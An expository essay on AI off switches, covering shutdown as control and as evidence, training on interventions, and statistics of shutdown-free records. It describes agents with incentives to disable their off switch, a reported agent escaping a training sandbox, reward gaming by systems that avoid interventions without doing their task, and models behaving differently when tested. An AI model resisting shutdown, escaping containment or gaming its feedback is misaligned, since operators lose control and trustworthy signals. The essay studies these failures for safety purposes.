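# Switching AI systems off: what the off switch can and cannot tell operators about safety

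## Switching off as a control and as a signal

An off switch is any means the people in charge of a machine have of stopping it. For an AI system, it may be a physical button, a terminal command or a message telling the system to halt. The system's operators are the people with the authority and means to stop it, and a press is any authorised act or request meant to do so. Off switches matter to AI safety because operators may need to stop a system that is doing damage. They can also lead people to infer that a system must have been working because its operators could have stopped it and did not. The off-switch assumption takes this inference to its limit by treating shutdown by operators as the only feedback on whether an AI system succeeds. Under this assumption, a system counts as a success as long as it is running and as a failure once its operators shut it down.

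Operators can learn little about a system's behavior from the fact that nobody switched it off. In the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs let a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the experiment, mentions no shutdown during that month. If the operators had known only that there was no shutdown, they could have concluded at most that nothing had happened that was both bad enough and visible enough to make somebody end the experiment. Even that would have been uncertain, because the experiment was meant to find out how well a model could run a small business over a long period, which gave them a reason to let even a failing shop continue.

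The operators learned how the model performed from the shop's accounts and messages. The shop lost money. For a time, the model told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied that it would bear the request in mind. It announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. On 1 April it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It also found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk and refused orders for harmful substances. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run a shop, and that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of the faults. A record of when the off switch was pressed supports neither conclusion, because it would look the same if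 the shop had made a large profit.

### Ending harm and recording a judgement

An off switch works as a control when pressing it ends harm, and as a signal when the press records that someone judged the system to be failing. The same press can work well as one and badly as the other.

In September 2026, Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) that an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's shutdown of the agent is easy to interpret as a signal because the agent was somewhere it should not have been. But the shutdown was slow as a control, since the agent ran for two and a half hours first.

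*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a robot that a person switches off with one that a random lightning strike disables. Either way, the robot stops, and so does any harm it was doing. But only the person's decision depends on how the robot was behaving, so only that decision is evidence about its behaviour, and only to the extent that people switch robots off for the right reasons.

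An unpressed off switch is harder to interpret than either of these. Operators may leave a system on because it is doing well, but also because they haven't noticed a problem, are busy, or would lose money by stopping it. Under the off-switch assumption, all these cases mean the same thing.

### Turing, Wiener and the coffee robot

The off switch entered the discussion of machine intelligence as a control. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May, Alan Turing (1951) considered machines that might think more intelligently than people. He thought that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing made this concession in passing and offered no theory of how the switch would work, but he assumed that somebody would know which moments were strategic.

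Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that when a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working switch cannot control a machine without information about what it is doing. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory whose program calls for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory's off switch would have worked throughout those six months, and a log of its use would have shown no faults.

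In Wiener's examples, the operators learn too little too late. The computer scientist Stuart Russell locates the problem in the machine instead. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he describes a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If it is sufficiently capable, it has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a fear of death or an instinct for survival, because being switched off would make it hard to fetch the coffee. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes a fuller version from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which extends the point to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi. Russell concludes that Turing's reliance on the off switch was misplaced, which is somewhat unfair because Turing had written only "even if".

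### Agents, rewards and expected utility

Russell's example relies on a few ideas from decision theory and machine learning. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, which includes thermostats and corporations. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has perceived.

Reward is the number a reinforcement learning system receives at each step. The system tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than early ones. Rewards can be very sparse. In Russell's backgammon example, the reward is zero for every move until the game ends, when the system receives a single score between −192 and +192. The learning algorithm has to work out from that score which earlier moves were good.

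A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Russell uses another example, a person in a garden, to show how utility differs from reward. Smelling a rose brings a small immediate reward, but the utility of being in the garden depends on everything that comes afterwards. It is therefore very different for someone about to get married than for someone about to begin a long prison sentence.

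Agents seldom know which outcome an action will bring. Expected utility deals with this by averaging: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose the coffee robot assigns 10 to delivering hot coffee and 0 to delivering none, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is

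$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9.$$

Suppose the robot can disable the switch in a minute, after which the coffee is certain to arrive but slightly cooler, with a utility of 9.5. A robot that maximises expected utility disables the switch. If the chance of a press were only 2%, leaving the switch alone would have an expected utility of 9.8, so the robot would not disable it. Neither calculation includes the owner's reason for pressing the switch. A robot whose utility function gave weight to the owner's wishes would assign different utilities and might choose differently.

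### The assumption and its five premises

The off-switch assumption has an exact form. Divide the time for which a system is in use into periods, say days, and number them from 1 to $T$. For each period $t$, write $x_t = 1$ if the operators press and $x_t = 0$ if they do not. Record nothing else: no accounts, complaints or logs of what the system did. The system succeeds if

$$x_1 = x_2 = \dots = x_T = 0.$$

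This record contains very little information. A shutdown ends the run, so each run produces a string of zeros with at most one 1, at the end. Over thirty days only 31 different records are possible, one for a press on each of the days and one for no press at all, which amounts to less than five bits of information about a month's work. If the system can resume after an interruption, the record can contain more than one 1, but each day still adds only a yes or a no.

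Such a record tracks success only if a 0 means that the system was not failing in that period and a 1 means that it was. Five premises would together make that true.

| Premise | What it requires | Everyday counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Enough | One yes-or-no signal carries everything that matters. | No inspector has ever closed the restaurant, and the food is still bad. |
| Notice | Operators detect failures. | A pipe leaks behind a wall for months while the household leaves the water on. |
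| Press | Operators press when, and only when, they judge that the system is failing. | A driver hears the engine knocking and keeps going because she is late. |
| Reach | A press ends the harm in time. | Someone switches off a phone after the message has gone. |
| Independence | The system does not influence whether operators press or whether the switch works. | A teenager turns the music down when the parents' car pulls in. |

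"Press" can also fail in the other direction, when people switch off a system that has nothing wrong with it. If a household turns off its boiler in May because it no longer needs the heating, the log still records a 1. "Reach" affects the record as well as control. Once a phone has sent a harmful message, there is little point in switching it off, so a harm that is over quickly may leave only zeros in the log.

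Parts of this list appear in research, usually as conditions on a safety proposal. Conitzer observes that letting humans decide when to shut an AI down works well only if they can judge whether it should stop and then act on that judgement. These conditions match "notice" and "press". Conitzer thinks neither is guaranteed, since people may struggle to assess the system and may be tempted to keep it running for its benefits. Researchers who study corrigibility address "independence" by asking how to build systems that tolerate or assist correction and shutdown.

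A failure of the "notice" premise may also cause the "independence" premise to fail. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI who each see only part of the situation. In that model, an AI can always defer to a perfectly rational human who is fully informed, but it can gain a new incentive to disable the switch if that human is only partly informed.

*Human Control* (2023) separates four quantities that the off-switch assumption combines into $x_t$. The first three are the human's request, the system's decision to obey, and whether the system and any subagents have in fact shut down. Only the fourth, the human's utility, measures success, and a system's policy counts as beneficial if the expected value of that utility is at least zero. A system can therefore do harm without ever being asked to stop, and a system that is asked to stop and obeys can still do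 well.

### Where weaker forms appear

No author seems to defend the assumption in its pure form. The closest is an anonymous comment in a LessWrong discussion, *what is wrong with this approach to corrigibility*. The commenter reasons that people keep running models that are interesting or useful and stop running the rest, so a model's reward is only a proxy for its continued existence, and being left on or shut down is the underlying "raw existential signal". This is a claim about which models survive, and the commenter offers it as a warning, because a model that happens to block its own shutdown also survives. The pure assumption is best treated as an idealisation, useful because several real practices and arguments rely on some of its premises.

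The most familiar of these arguments is that a dangerous system would simply be turned off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls it a natural objection to the claim that AI threatens human existence. Russell lists it among the objections that fail, replying that a superintelligent entity would hardly overlook the possibility. The argument treats the switch only as a control, so it does not need the premise "enough", but it does need the other four. Wiener's examples count against "notice" and "reach", and Russell's reply counts against "independence". That reply does not settle the matter, because Thorstad contends that the standard arguments for shutdown resistance need substantial further assumptions before they show that a system on the way to causing a catastrophe would be hard to stop.

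A second, weaker form is the performance statistic. An operator reports that a system has run for a year without an emergency stop and treats the absence of stops as evidence that the system works. The figure is useful, though few people would rely on it alone. It is weakest as evidence when failures are slow or hard to notice, as the office shop's losses were.

The assumption also has a counterpart in training, where pressing the off switch counts as a penalty and the system adjusts its policy to avoid it. *Reward button alignment* describes a closely related scheme, in which a person offers to press a button whenever an advanced AI does what the person asks, and the press itself is the reward. The post calls this a very bad plan because the AI would want to seize the button and get rid of anyone who might take it away. The reward button at least rewards the AI for work done, whereas a shutdown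 penalty only distinguishes systems that provoked a press from systems that did not.

Other designs reverse what a shutdown indicates. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, proposes systems whose single final goal is to be shut down, with barriers to shutdown that are removed once the system has completed its tasks for humans. Conitzer explores a similar goal as a failsafe, so that a system capable enough to be dangerous would use its abilities to switch itself off. Under either design, a shutdown could mean that everything had gone to plan, and a long period without one might mean only that the system had not yet found a way to stop.

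## Training a system on interruptions alone

Some machine-learning methods apply the premise "enough" almost literally. A robot acts while a person watches, and whenever the person steps in, the learning algorithm counts the intervention against what the robot was doing. Most of these interventions are interruptions, since the robot carries on afterwards. If one yes-or-no signal conveyed everything that matters, a robot could learn its whole job this way. Robots have learned real tasks from interventions, but their trainers also supplied other information, either through the reward or through the rule for when to step in.

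### A car and its safety driver

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put a small electric car on a 250-metre stretch of private road with a safety driver. A neural network, which began with random parameters, chose the steering and target speed from a single camera image and the car's current speed and steering angle. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the driver took over, ending the episode, and returned the car to the middle of the lane for the next one. In the better of two versions, which compressed the camera image first, the car drove the whole road without a takeover after 11 training episodes, which took about 15 minutes. A car that drove straight at a constant speed needed 11 takeovers on the same road.

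The car learned from a reward equal to its forward speed at each step, as well as from the takeovers themselves. A parked car would have earned nothing, and a takeover lowered the total by cutting off the distance the car could still have covered. When an episode ended for some reason other than bad driving, often because somebody else wanted to use the road, the driver could use an "undo" command to restore the network to its state before the episode. The car therefore learned only from the stops that the driver considered its fault.

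Kendall and colleagues pointed out several weaknesses in this reward. It does not depend on where the car is supposed to go, and a car could score well by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. The signal also weakens as the car improves, because the driver intervenes less often. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a later experiment with a real vehicle. Takeovers were frequent during the first 10,000 steps, but by 80,000 steps the vehicle could finish its route without one. From then on, takeovers alone could not help a learning algorithm distinguish adequate driving from excellent driving.

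### Punishing the step before an intervention

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) removed the reward for progress. The step just before an intervention earns −1 and every other step earns 0. They reason that people can often spot a mistake without being able to correct it well. When a safety driver brakes hard just before a crash, the timing shows that the car should have avoided that position, even though the braking isn't a demonstration of good driving.

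In simulation, Luo and colleagues built an artificial expert from two parts. One part chose the expert's own actions and could be very bad at the task. The other estimated how good any action was and decided when to intervene. In one task, a two-legged figure had to walk, and scores were scaled so that a reference expert gets 100. An expert that scored only about 20 itself trained a policy that scored about 103. When the same expert intervened at random moments, the trained policy scored about 19. When the estimate used to time the interventions was based on data from a very poor walker, the trained policy scored about 34. The interventions were useful because they were timed using an estimate that was already accurate for the task.

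The method also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test trials. In a separate task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. The conditions were favourable for a human supervisor because each attempt lasted at most five seconds and the operator could take control by touching a mouse. The training data also included five imperfect demonstrations and the operator's corrections, so the robot had examples of the task as well as penalties.

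Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee for the method. Let $V^\star$ be the value of the best possible policy under the true task reward, which the algorithm never sees, and let $V^{\text{learned}}$ be the value of the policy it ends up with. Let $V^{\text{exp}}$ be the value of the operator's own way of acting, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ the value of the reference policy by which the operator judges the robot. Then

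$$V^\star - V^{\text{learned}} \le \min\{V^\star - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^\star - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-g}.$$

Here $g$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count. The operator's tolerance, $\delta$, is how far an action can fall short before it counts as bad, and $\epsilon$ is the rate at which the learned policy acts differently from the operator's policy or from the reference policy, whichever rate is higher. If the last term is small, the learned policy does at most slightly worse than the better of those two policies. With $g = 0.99$ and task rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100. A tolerance of 0.05 and a disagreement rate of 20% then add at most 1 to the shortfall, but a tolerance of 0.5 and a rate of 80% add up to 40.

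The theorem's conditions are demanding. In every state, the operator must intervene with some fixed probability above one half if the robot's action falls short by more than $\delta$, and with one minus that probability otherwise. The operator must judge actions by their long-run value for the real task. The rule must not penalise the operator's policy or the reference policy, and the algorithm must find a policy that does as well as possible on the intervention reward. The theorem therefore shows that interventions can be enough to learn from if the premises "notice" and "press" already hold in a probabilistic form.

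### Why doing nothing scores best

A simpler model shows what happens when operators press only in response to harm. Suppose a press ends the run and earns −1, and every other step earns 0. If the chance of a press at each step is $h$, the value $V$ of being at the start of a step has two parts. With probability $h$ the run ends with −1, and with probability $1-h$ the system reaches an identical step, whose value counts at the discount $g$:

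$$V = -h + (1-h)\,gV, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{-h}{1-g(1-h)}.$$

| Chance of a press at each step | Average steps until a press | Value when $g = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.92 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | −0.09 |
| 0 | No press ever comes | 0 |

The differences come from discounting. Without it ($g = 1$), every system with any constant chance of a press would be worth −1, because a press would come eventually. If the system resumes after each interruption, as in RLIF, and the steps under human control are ignored, the value becomes $-h/(1-g)$. That gives −1 for a press every hundred steps on average and −0.1 for one every thousand. In both versions, a system reaches the maximum value of 0 by never provoking a press.

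A warehouse robot might carry boxes all day and make a mistake serious enough for an operator to press the off switch about once in a thousand steps. Its value would be −0.09. A robot that never leaves its charging bay and is never stopped would have a value of 0, so an algorithm that maximises this value will select the robot in the bay, however many boxes the other one carries. A stationary car also gets 0 under the reward that Kendall and colleagues used, but 0 is the lowest possible score under that reward.

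*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system learned to avoid interventions without doing its task. The task, Lunar Lander, is to land a simulated spacecraft safely, and simple rules, including one based on vertical speed, triggered interventions. A craft trained with RLIF avoided interventions by staying away from the ground. Training with another algorithm, RIFT, also reduced interventions, but the craft still landed.

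A penalty can have a similar but less extreme effect. In a simulated running task, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found that larger penalties for interventions made the trained runner safer but lowered its score on the task. The company Cursor had a related problem with Composer, a coding model that it trains on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Composer's reward included more than users' objections, so this was not a pure test of learning from interruptions. But Cursor found the fault by monitoring how often the model edited code, which a record of objections would not have included, and then changed the reward.

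### What a press leaves out

Pressing the off switch does not identify which action was at fault. A robot may grip a cup badly and drop it forty steps later, when the operator steps in. Reinforcement learning can work out which actions were at fault over many attempts, but a single press provides little data for this. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads a penalty over several steps before an intervention and makes it heavier for the later ones, which amounts to a guess about how quickly mistakes become visible. *RePO-VLA* (2026) instead labels actions that led to a problem 0 and actions that corrected it 1, even within the same attempt. These labels require information about the recovery, which a shutdown does not provide.

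A press also fails to distinguish a scratched box from an injured worker if both earn −1. The size of the penalty matters when a system can also earn rewards for its work. In *Trial without Error* (2017), people watched a learning system play Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions, which also earned a penalty. For a comparison system that nobody blocked, the researchers wanted the penalty to be much larger than anything the system could earn in an episode, so that no gain could outweigh a catastrophe. They could not do this in Space Invaders because their algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1. A training signal that contains only presses, each with the same penalty, also cannot mark some outcomes as worse than others.

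Training on interruptions alone also leaves out how much good a system does. Two warehouse robots whose off switches are equally likely to be pressed get the same value even if one carries ten times as many boxes.

Finally, an intervention hides what would have happened without it. If an operator stops a robot arm just above a glass, nobody finds out whether the arm would have turned aside, but the algorithm penalises the movement anyway. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) warns that if nothing limits how often a guardian steps in, a driving policy can earn a high reward under supervision and still be unable to finish the task alone. That is a good reason to penalise interventions, but someone must also check what the system can do without them.

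### Stopping a useless machine

Operators could respond to the do-nothing problem by stopping a machine for being useless. The artificial expert in RLIF effectively did this, since it usually intervened when standing still was much worse for the task than the expert's own action. Suppose operators press with probability $u$ at each step when a machine is idle. The formula then gives the idle machine a lower value than the working one whenever $u$ is greater than $h$, the working machine's chance of a press. If $h$ is one in a thousand, this seems easy to arrange.

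Timing makes it harder. Suppose operators always stop an idle machine, but wait until step 500 to be sure that it is idle. Discounting shrinks the penalty to about −0.007, so the idle machine still scores better than the working machine, which scores −0.09. To reverse the order, operators would have to stop the idle machine by about step 239, although the working machine runs for 1,000 steps on average before a press. The cutoff is earlier than that average because some of the working machine's presses come early, when discounting reduces the penalty least.

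Most useless machines are also harder to recognise than one that sits in a charging bay. A robot may move boxes back and forth to no purpose, or do only 60% of the work it could. For training to favour a robot that does 90%, operators would have to press the switch more often on the one that does 60%, so they would have to measure how much each robot achieves. If they can do that, they could usually give the measurement to the learning algorithm directly and save the switch for emergencies. RLIF does have a real advantage, though, in tasks such as unfolding a cloth, where people easily recognise poor work but would struggle to write a formula for it. It has much less of an advantage in work like running the office shop, where a day's messages can look fine while the business loses money.

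### What roboticists add to interventions

Robotics researchers have generally kept interventions as a training signal and added others. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated car 10 points for completing a manoeuvre and −10 for a crash, plus terms for speed or steering. They also deducted 10 points for an intervention, but only at the moment the person took over, because the person was driving after that. They assumed that people intervene only when the car behaves badly, which is close to the premise "press".

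Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, define the objective as task reward minus a penalty for each intervention. They argue that most human effort in training robots goes into attempts that are safe but make no progress. Their system therefore learns to estimate progress from successful and failed attempts. If the estimate stays flat or falls over several steps, a recovery policy takes control and steers the robot towards a more promising position, often without a human. Across five tasks with a real arm, the robot succeeded in 88% of test attempts, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, a method that relies on human corrections. The share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%.

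The follow-up paper, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), directly compares intervention rates with success. On another set of five tasks, humans controlled 54.03% of training steps under HIL-SERL and only 14.29% under AutoSERL, which automates much of the help. Yet robots trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in 83.67% of later tests, compared with 73.67% for AutoSERL. Ranking the two methods by how rarely humans stepped in would have favored the method with the lower success rate. UniIntervene++ did best on both measures, with 0.77% of steps under human control and 89.67% success, but automated help still controlled more than half of the training steps. In towel folding, no human took control during training, and the robot still failed 15% of its tests.

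Other recent methods use interventions mainly to learn how to act. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) rewards a robot according to whether each attempt succeeds and uses human interventions as examples of how to correct mistakes. It also trains an estimate of how many steps remain until success, which lets the algorithm favor faster work. *BEE* (2026) uses corrections to learn which parts of a movement need precision. Training keeps the robot close to the human's movements where the model predicts that people would correct it consistently, and allows more freedom where it predicts that their corrections would vary.

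At intervals during training, Lin and colleagues also test what the robot can do without help. Their system temporarily turns off automated assistance and lets the robot's own policy act, with a human ready to take over if the robot becomes unsafe. To pass, the robot must either complete the task or stay near the path of a successful demonstration and make enough progress along it. An arm that does nothing will usually fail, unless the demonstrator was also almost still at that point.

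## What a record without shutdowns can show

As a robot learns its task, its trainers step in less often, and more sessions pass without an intervention. Operators of a finished system may see none from the first day and for months afterward. A long record without shutdowns can be evidence that a system rarely fails. The strength of that evidence depends on how many sessions the record covers and how often a failure would have led somebody to press the switch.

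### The rule of three

A session is one use of the system, such as a conversation or a delivery. Let $f$ be the chance that the system fails in a session, $d$ the chance that operators notice the failure, and $w$ the chance that they then press. If operators never press without a failure, the chance of a press in any session is

$$p = f \times d \times w.$$

The premises "notice" and "press" set $d$ and $w$ to 1, which makes the press rate equal to the failure rate.

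If sessions are independent and $p$ stays the same, the chance of getting through $n$ sessions without a press is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest press rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After $n$ sessions without a press, they can say with 95% confidence that the press rate is at most about $3/n$. This means that if the rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty records of $n$ sessions would contain no presses. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is that low.

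Operators care about failures more than presses, and dividing by $d \times w$ converts one limit into the other:

$$f \le \frac{3}{n \times d \times w}.$$

For 10,000 sessions without a press, the limits are as follows.

| Share of failures that lead to a press ($d \times w$) | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures to expect in 10,000 sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 6 |
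| 0.1 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 300 |
| 0 | None | Any number |

Operators can't tell from the record alone which row applies, but they could find out by staging failures among the real sessions and counting how many lead them to press the switch. If they stage 50 and press the switch for 5 of them, $d \times w$ is about 0.1, provided real failures are as easy to spot as staged ones.

A single press of the off switch weakens the statistical case only slightly. With one press in $n$ sessions, the upper limit on the press rate rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so after 10,000 sessions, operators who catch every failure could still put the failure rate below 0.05%. Under the off-switch assumption, the same press would change the result from success to failure.

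### Starting from a suspicion

Unlike the rule of three, Bayes' theorem includes operators' prior beliefs about the system. Suppose operators never stop a safe system and think there is a 10% chance that this one is unsafe. If it is unsafe, it fails in one session out of a hundred, and operators press the off switch after one failure in ten, so the press rate is 0.001 per session.

After 1,000 quiet sessions, an unsafe system had a chance of $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, of producing this record, while a safe one was certain to. The chance that the system is unsafe is now

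$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.999^{1000}}{0.1 \times 0.999^{1000} + 0.9} \approx 0.039.$$

The record without shutdowns has lowered the operators' estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe from 10% to 3.9%. That is a useful reduction, but if the system is unsafe, it has probably already failed about nine times without anyone pressing the switch. If the operators had been certain to catch every failure, the same 1,000 sessions would have lowered the chance to about one in 200,000.

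If an unsafe system fails only where operators cannot notice, it is as likely as a safe system to produce a record without shutdowns. The chance that a system with such a record is unsafe therefore stays at 10%, however many sessions the record covers.

Operators may not know which kind of unsafe system they might have. Suppose they split their 10% equally between a system whose failures they sometimes catch, as in the first example, and one whose failures they never catch. After 1,000 sessions without a shutdown, the total falls to about 7%, and nearly three quarters of that is the chance that the system is the second kind. More sessions without a shutdown can't bring the total below about 5.3%. To reduce it further, the operators would need to look for hidden failures directly, for example by auditing a sample of finished work.

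### When the sessions are not alike

Both calculations assume that sessions are independent and that the system, its work and its operators stay the same. Real deployments often break these assumptions.

Suppose 10,000 sessions come from 100 customers, each repeating a single request of their own. If the system either always handles a given customer's request or always fails at it, the record contains only about 100 separate tests. Even if operators would have caught every failure, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3% on the share of customers whose requests the system fails to handle, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent sessions.

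If a company updated the model 1,000 sessions ago, only those sessions test the current version directly, so the limit is 0.3% instead of 0.03%. The earlier 9,000 sessions help only if the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. Giving the system new tools or a new kind of customer has the same effect, even if the model stays the same.

The chance that operators press the switch can also change while the system stays the same. Operators may pay less attention after months without a shutdown, which lowers $d$ even as the longer record seems to justify more confidence. Some language models can recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so test sessions without a shutdown may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

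Which record a company publishes also matters. If it runs 20 systems, each with a press rate of $3/n$, it can expect one of them to get through $n$ sessions without a press by luck. A customer who sees only that system's record would be wrong to apply the rule of three to it.

### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars provide a large public record of interruptions. From 2014, California required companies testing them to report each year how often a safety driver had taken control because of a technical failure or some other concern. These takeovers are called disengagements. The California Department of Motor Vehicles gave the total distance for the year to November 2025 in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), and said that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

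People used them to judge companies anyway. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog noted that Nuro's cars had averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024, and said this was hardly a vote of confidence. The cars may have become worse, but the mileage figure alone can't show that, because it would also have fallen if Nuro had moved its testing to busier streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. Busier streets raise $f$, and more cautious drivers raise the press rate even if $f$ stays the same.

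Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* describes a similar complaint from Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise. Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution in situations that the car could have handled. Vogt also thought that using disengagement rates as a benchmark was leading companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places. According to Claims Journal (2020), he suggested reviewing large amounts of raw video instead, and Chris Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora and a former head of Google's self-driving team, also objected to the benchmark. Both men had a commercial interest in how outsiders judged their companies, but their objection is still valid.

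A safety driver who takes over early, out of caution, is doing the job well. But if the company's reputation depends on the disengagement rate, its managers have a reason to prefer drivers who wait. Testing can then become more dangerous even as the rate falls.

California adopted new rules in April 2026 that drop the requirement. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old rule required companies to report even routine and precautionary takeovers, while the new one covers only takeovers prompted by a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report these every month, with the time, place and cause, starting 120 days after the regulations take effect.

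The new rule should remove many false alarms from the count, but the manufacturer has to decide which takeovers followed a malfunction. The California DMV limits that discretion by requiring a report whatever a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover. Companies must also report hard braking and cases where a driverless car becomes immobilised. The car's instruments can detect hard braking, so that count doesn't depend on a safety driver noticing a problem and deciding to act.

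### How many miles would be enough

A cleaner test would ignore takeovers and count the harm itself. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety this way. If $R$ is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure and $C$ is the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is

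$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

At 95% confidence, this calculation is the rule of three with miles in place of sessions. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that their rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for less severe outcomes and for two harder tasks, estimating a failure rate precisely and showing that self-driving cars do better than human drivers.

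| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. It would need nearly 10,000 years to detect a 5% improvement in the death rate.

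These distances are long because deaths are rare. If the cars improve, deaths become rarer, and estimating the rate takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, such as simulations and tests of particular scenarios.

A larger fleet collects evidence faster. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and argued that widespread deployment would be the true test. But a company that collects evidence this way exposes the public to the risk it is trying to measure. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would die over that distance.

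Fleets have grown since 2016, when Google had 55 test cars. By June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the first figure in the table, which applies only to miles without a death, so the total distance is not enough to answer the question. Any change in the cars' software or operating areas would also make the early miles weaker evidence about the current cars.

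Kalra and Paddock's calculation also relies on more complete data than a shutdown record provides. Road deaths are hard to miss, so nearly all of them are counted, whether or not anybody tried to stop the car. A shutdown record includes only the failures that led someone to press the off switch. If only one serious failure in ten led to a press, the operator would need ten times as many sessions without a shutdown to reach the same conclusion.

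### Frequent failures and rare catastrophes

Ordinary crashes are common enough to measure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. The figure is based on 64 driverless crashes, enough to estimate Waymo's crash rate to within about 25% by Kalra and Paddock's method. That margin is much smaller than the gap between the cars and human drivers.

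Even so, the comparison took a lot of work. Researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records and used the damage and injuries to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies did not publish their driverless mileage. Waymo's crash rate in Austin came out 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was too small to show much either way.

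A record of presses can also be informative when failures are frequent, visible and quick to judge. Suppose an operator watches a robot sort each parcel and stops it whenever it chooses the wrong bin. After 300 parcels without a stop, the operator can put the error rate below about 1%, and an afternoon's work may be enough to show whether a new version is worse. Conditions were similar for the robot arm that learned to fit a peg into a hole. A record of presses is much less informative about a system that gives slightly bad financial advice, because the customer may not find out for years.

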